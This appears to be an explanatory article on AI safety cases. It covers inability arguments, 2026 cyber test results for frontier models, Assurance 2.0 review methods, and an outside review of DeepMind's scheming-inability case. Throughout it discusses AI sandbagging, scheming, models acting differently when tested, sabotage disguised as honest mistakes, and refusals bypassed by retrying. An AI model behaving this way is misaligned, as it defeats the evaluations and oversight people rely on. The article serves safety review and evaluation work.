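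The reply is that a safety case has to show acceptable risk, not certainty. Clymer and colleagues consider capability tests strong evidence when the developer can demonstrate a large margin of safety. Their example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even though nobody can rule out every future improvement to the software around it. Developers can also sometimes argue from a system's design. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) note that GPT-2's architecture and training data are enough to show that it cannot process audio. When a model fails every task, they suggest breaking the tasks into smaller steps to estimate how close it came, which would help a developer show that the margin is real.

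Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. Here evaluators need to find only what attackers could get a system to do, not everything it could do. In principle they can do this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training. The argument then depends on preventing attackers from obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not nation states, and that the evaluations of 2024 still fell short.

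This exception fits the template's example of a technical non-expert better than it fits most risk models. But non-experts can download tools that experts have built, so evaluators still have to do better than the best publicly available tools, including those that appear after the model is released.

The two sides disagree more about strong systems than about weak ones. In 2024, AISI called the template's argument "good and indicative" for systems with low enough capabilities, but said this might no longer hold for more capable ones. A wide margin can leave room for an unknown improvement in elicitation, but the worked example, at 9 against 16, does not have one.

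### The strongest models in 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) bears directly on C2.1, the claim that a system would not uplift attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. It describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

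GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of $429. AISI observed both models forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

The test conditions limit what these results show:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.
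- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders.
- A configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The results therefore do not show that the models could break in from outside or avoid a working security team, but AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

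C2.1 still fails despite these limits. The claim is about systems without safeguards, so disabling them was the right choice. Attackers do sometimes start with a foothold, and the template's $1,000 budget for a technical non-expert would pay for several runs at the median cost. The range did not simulate critical infrastructure, so it does not test C3.1 exactly, but C2.1 covers every realistic setting, so one clear counterexample refutes it.

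OpenAI had already stopped claiming inability for these models. A model reaches "Critical", the top cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework, if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. As in a safety case, the burden was to show that the model lacked the capability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published in November, rated both models in that release Critical, and AISI says its own results support the rating. The mention of novel attacks is also a problem for C2.2, the template's other branch, which relies on the developer to notice such attacks after release.

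Earlier test results for the same models show how a reassuring score could have misled a developer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. On simulated network attacks, they scored 100% and 94%. These gaps are small compared with the one on AISI's range, where one model always succeeded and the other always failed. Goemans and colleagues flagged this risk in D5.2, their defeater about interacting skills.

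Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later saw the same model compromise a hardened network in every attempt. The two evaluators used different targets, and a configuration error helped the model in AISI's test, so both findings may be correct. But a developer who had based a general claim of inability on Irregular's finding would have had to withdraw that claim.

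GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't prove inability either. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text it processes) or different prompts.

### From inability to safeguards

Developers had made the same change for biological weapons a year earlier. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that until about May 2025, developers said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists create biological weapons. They now argued that filters would block harmful answers and security would prevent extremists from stealing the weights. Stein-Perlman found the evidence for the filters reasonable in some cases, especially Anthropic's, but doubted most of the security claims.

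OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors use and refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. These are control arguments, so a reviewer has to ask whether the safeguards will hold, which a capability score does not measure.

Developers still use inability arguments for less capable models and more demanding thresholds. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at "High" rather than "Critical" for cyber, which implies that the model lacks the abilities that define "Critical". The four developers in Stein-Perlman's account conceded that their 2025 models might help extremists with biology, but did not concede that the models would substantially help states.

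Developers who publish their models' weights cannot rely on monitoring, filters or limits on users because, as The Decoder points out, these work only while the developer controls access. In one case, testers got past the refusals of an open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by trying again. Inability may be the only strong argument that an open model is safe from misuse, but it is harder to make because attackers can fine-tune the weights that evaluators tested.

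## Reviewing the finished argument

Developers write their own safety cases and usually want to release the system, so someone else needs to check the result. One method for this is Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby designed for safety-critical systems in general. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues applied it to the template by Goemans and colleagues. In 2026 another team with Barrett as lead author used it to review an inability case published by Google DeepMind.

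### The three stages of Assurance 2.0

The reviewer starts with the positive case, which is the argument for safety as the developer presents it. Each deductive step must be valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Where a claim depends on evidence, the evidence must be strong enough to pass a threshold set in advance. Barrett and colleagues follow Bloomfield and Rushby in recommending only the two rules of deduction used in their seven-day shutdown example: joining claims with "and", and using a side-claim to draw the conclusion.

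To weigh a piece of evidence, the reviewer compares the probability of the claim before seeing it, P(C), with the probability afterwards, P(C|E). The simplest measure is the difference between the two. Suppose a reviewer was already 90% sure that a small model could not find vulnerabilities, and a failed test raises this to 92%. The test contributed very little to the reviewer's confidence. A second test adds most when its result is likely if the claim is true but would have been surprising given the first result alone. This is another reason why near-identical tasks add little. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much weight is enough, so reviewers have to set a threshold for each system.

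The second stage is the negative case, a deliberate search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to favour evidence that their system is safe, so they propose a process like a trial, with one side arguing for the safety case and the other against it. The team that wrote the case attacks it first, partly by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Their colleagues who did not work on the case then attack it, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch.

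Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks, and every claim above that one, unsupported. By this rule, the cyber template does not yet support its top claim, because it lists eight defeaters and only suggests ways to deal with them. That is acceptable in a template, but a developer who filled in the test scores and left the defeaters open would not have a finished safety case.

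In the third stage, the reviewer records any doubts that remain, and someone must assess the risk they pose and accept it. Only minor doubts belong here, since a serious one means the case has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby's categories cover doubts about the reasoning and the evidence. Barrett and colleagues propose extending them to doubts about outside conditions that the developer cannot control. They also point out that Assurance 2.0 lacks guidance on how to assess the risk from a remaining doubt.

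### Calculating confidence

Goemans and colleagues suggested attaching probabilities to the claims in their template, and Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Suppose a claim C follows from sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W, all of which must be true. The product method multiplies their probabilities:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each part, meaning one minus its probability, and subtracts the total from one. This gives a lower limit:

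P(C) ≥ 1 − {[1 − P(W)] + [1 − P(S₁)] + … + [1 − P(Sₙ)]}

Barrett and colleagues applied both formulas to the seven-day example, their own hypothetical expansion of the template's monitoring branch, C2.2. The example contains none of the capability tests. Seven of its parts need a probability: the evidence for detecting the attack, for revising the safety case and for shutting the system down; a side-claim about each of these; and the side-claim that rules out delays between the three steps.

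If all seven parts have the same probability p, an overall confidence of 95% requires:

- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. The table shows how quickly the overall figure falls below that level.

| Confidence in each of the seven parts | Overall, by product | Overall, by sum of doubts |
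|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% (the formula gives a negative number) |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence on questions such as whether executives would really shut down a product. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and with 50 of them, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

The uncertainty in the capability branch is in different places. Barrett and colleagues would give C7.1, the claim that the system did not beat the apprentice baseline, a probability of 1 once a reviewer has confirmed the score. Nearly all the uncertainty is then in the claims that connect the score to real attacks, such as C5.1 on the choice of tasks and C7.x on elicitation.

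The low totals may understate the probability that the whole argument is true. The product method assumes that the parts are independent, but the same staff and budget might support detection, revision and shutdown. If so, the three would tend to succeed or fail together, and multiplying their probabilities would make the total too low. The sum-of-doubts method gives a lower limit that holds however the parts are related, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they say that it also assumes independence. Allowing for dependence can raise the total no higher than the probability of the weakest part, because every part must be true. A total of 95% therefore still requires at least 95% in each part.

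Thorough cases also score lower, because every extra claim with any doubt attached reduces the overall score. A developer who writes down a hidden assumption therefore gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to correct for this by raising the score by hand, but that makes the result more subjective and harder to reproduce.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute figures mean little and advise using them only for comparisons, such as between two versions of an argument. Many practitioners are sceptical even of such comparisons. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had negative views of quantitative methods and one of whom had a positive view.

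Comparing the figures still helps a developer decide what to work on. In one illustration, Barrett and colleagues put the evidence for detection at 60% and the evidence for revision at 90%. Raising the first figure to 90% would multiply the total by 1.5, while raising the second to 99% would multiply it by only 1.1. The developer should therefore improve its monitoring first, even if nobody trusts the total.

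### Defeater probabilities from simulated experts

These formulas need probabilities that experts often disagree about. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers and revises them over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate a panel of 50 experts. They gave the experts 40 roles, including macroeconomist and technology futurist. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers varied less between rounds.

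The researchers asked this panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven answers fell between 62% and 73%, and the highest was for the defeater that threat actors may have better training data than the evaluators. The eighth defeater, that a scheming model resists fine-tuning, was put at 19%. If the eight were independent and the figures correct, the chance that none held would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, since they expect developers to resolve or reduce most of the defeaters.

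The figures deserve caution for other reasons too. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The similar answers from ten repeat runs show only that the method is repeatable.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel's accuracy on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found it better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. Those questions had definite yes-or-no answers, whereas no date or outcome could settle a defeater such as "serious attacks may stay undisclosed". The probability of that defeater also doesn't measure how much the secrecy would weaken the case. Seven of the panel's eight figures are within 11 points of each other, so they give a developer little help in ranking the defeaters. The researchers suggest combining simulated and human experts.

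### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

A real safety case provided a fuller test of the method. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers do not share. The argument was that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. DeepMind used behavioural tests to argue that Gemini did not meet these requirements.

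*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by six people. Each worked about one day a week for three months, so the six together spent roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

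The reviewers thought DeepMind presented its argument clearly and was unusually open about the argument's reliance on tests and some of its defeaters. They also praised DeepMind's thoughtful evaluations and its decision to release them publicly.

The reviewers judged that the evidence gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on DeepMind's tests. It gave only weak support to the claims that matter for deployment, namely that the model lacks the relevant stealth and awareness in actual use. A deployed system may have tools, memory and supporting software that the tested model did not. They also found no proof that the model had not sandbagged.

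They reported these judgements in words rather than numbers. They explained that numerical estimates would have been highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise calculation would also not have settled the main dispute, which was over whether the tests resembled deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for examining it from different angles but did not find the outputs directly useful.

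The reviewers also looked for real events that contradicted DeepMind's premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither event involved stealth; in each case, one bad change got through ordinary controls on a system with wide reach.

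CrowdStrike is the better counter-example because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they set at $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns a model that causes harm on purpose. DeepMind could reply that overseers watch for sabotage more closely than for mistakes. But a saboteur might only need a change that looks like an honest mistake, and the CrowdStrike case shows how much damage such a change can do.

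Many of the other problems concerned scope. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The top claim in the diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than the accompanying text, which mostly discussed harm from scheming.

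The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they were unsure whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Some of the omissions would matter much less in a research paper. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

### Reusing the case alongside safeguards

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the same argument when it is no longer the only defence. They imagined a robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants to write product code with an agent based on Gemini 2.5, and tried to use DeepMind's case as one component of RobotCorp's own safety case.

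DeepMind's argument was a poor fit for RobotCorp. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier review. The argument also depended on oversight by people inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get. For this reason, the team suggests that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case.

The team then added safeguards, including checks on the agent's code and robots that could tolerate some faults. They listed 18 defeaters for the combined case, 11 of them against the inability argument. Many of these, they write, would be "fatal for an inability argument alone" but matter less when the case rests mostly on other safeguards. For example, a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour could invalidate the evidence of inability without affecting the evidence for the controls.

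This result is provisional because RobotCorp is fictional and the team had not gathered evidence that the safeguards would work. The safeguards also had serious defeaters of their own, since the agent might act faster than people could respond, or several controls might fail for the same reason. The team changed the decision under review from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. They also planned to remove the inability argument from the next version.

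The team still sees some value in inability arguments. One that made no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers, who could rely on it in their own safety cases. But the team expects such arguments to stop being viable for the most capable systems.

The paper's main proposal is that decision-makers show they understand a safety case before relying on it. They would explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if some evidence proved weaker than expected, and list the parts they do not understand. The team designed such tests but has not yet tried them.

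### A case built around hazards

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to safety cases that rely on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In an example safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, they start with hazardous events and argue that the developer has controlled each one over the whole life of the system.

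The example covers two events: a model giving users dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For CBRN information, controls during development include filtering the training data and training the model further to limit harmful answers. Later controls include checking users' identities and monitoring the model's output.

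| | Goemans and colleagues | Feakins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deployment does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. |
| First division | Conventional and novel attacks | Hazardous events |
| Main reason for safety | The system lacks the capability. | The developer has controlled the hazards. |
| Stages covered | Mostly tests before release, with monitoring afterwards | Development, deployment and the period after deployment |
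| Typical evidence | A score no higher than a human baseline | A measured reduction in harmful output |

The example's evidence is less complete than the cyber template's. Feakins and colleagues leave the results as placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful output compared with earlier models. Even with a number filled in, a relative decrease would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable, because a model could still be dangerous after a 90% reduction if the earlier one was dangerous enough. The cyber template handles this better because it compares the system with people of known skill.

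The two approaches could support each other. If a developer removed hazardous material from the training data, reviewers would have a reason to expect a poor test score, and sandbagging would be a less likely explanation for it. Tests would still be necessary, since developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities from how they trained it.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend a hazard log, which records each hazard and the work done on it, and a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under UK safety regulation, developers should keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, a score below the danger threshold would not be enough if a cheap safeguard could reduce the risk further.

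### A reviewer's checklist

This checklist draws on all of these works:

1. Establish which decision the case supports, which system and users it covers, and when it expires.
2. Read the case alone and list the ways the system could cause harm before looking at the developer's list or talking to other reviewers.
3. Check that the top claim matches the text and that key terms keep the same meaning throughout.
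4. Find the side-claim for each step and the evidence for it.
5. Ask how likely the same test results would be if the system did have the capability.
6. Search for real incidents that contradict the case's general claims.
7. Check whether the claimed inability depends on oversight or other safeguards, and whether every user will have them.
8. Treat a claim as unsupported while any defeater against it remains open.
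9. Find out who accepted each remaining doubt, and why.
10. Use calculated probabilities only to compare arguments or find weak points.
11. Ask what the developer did to reduce the risk during training and what it will do after release.
12. Have the decision-maker explain the case without help and say which findings would change the decision.
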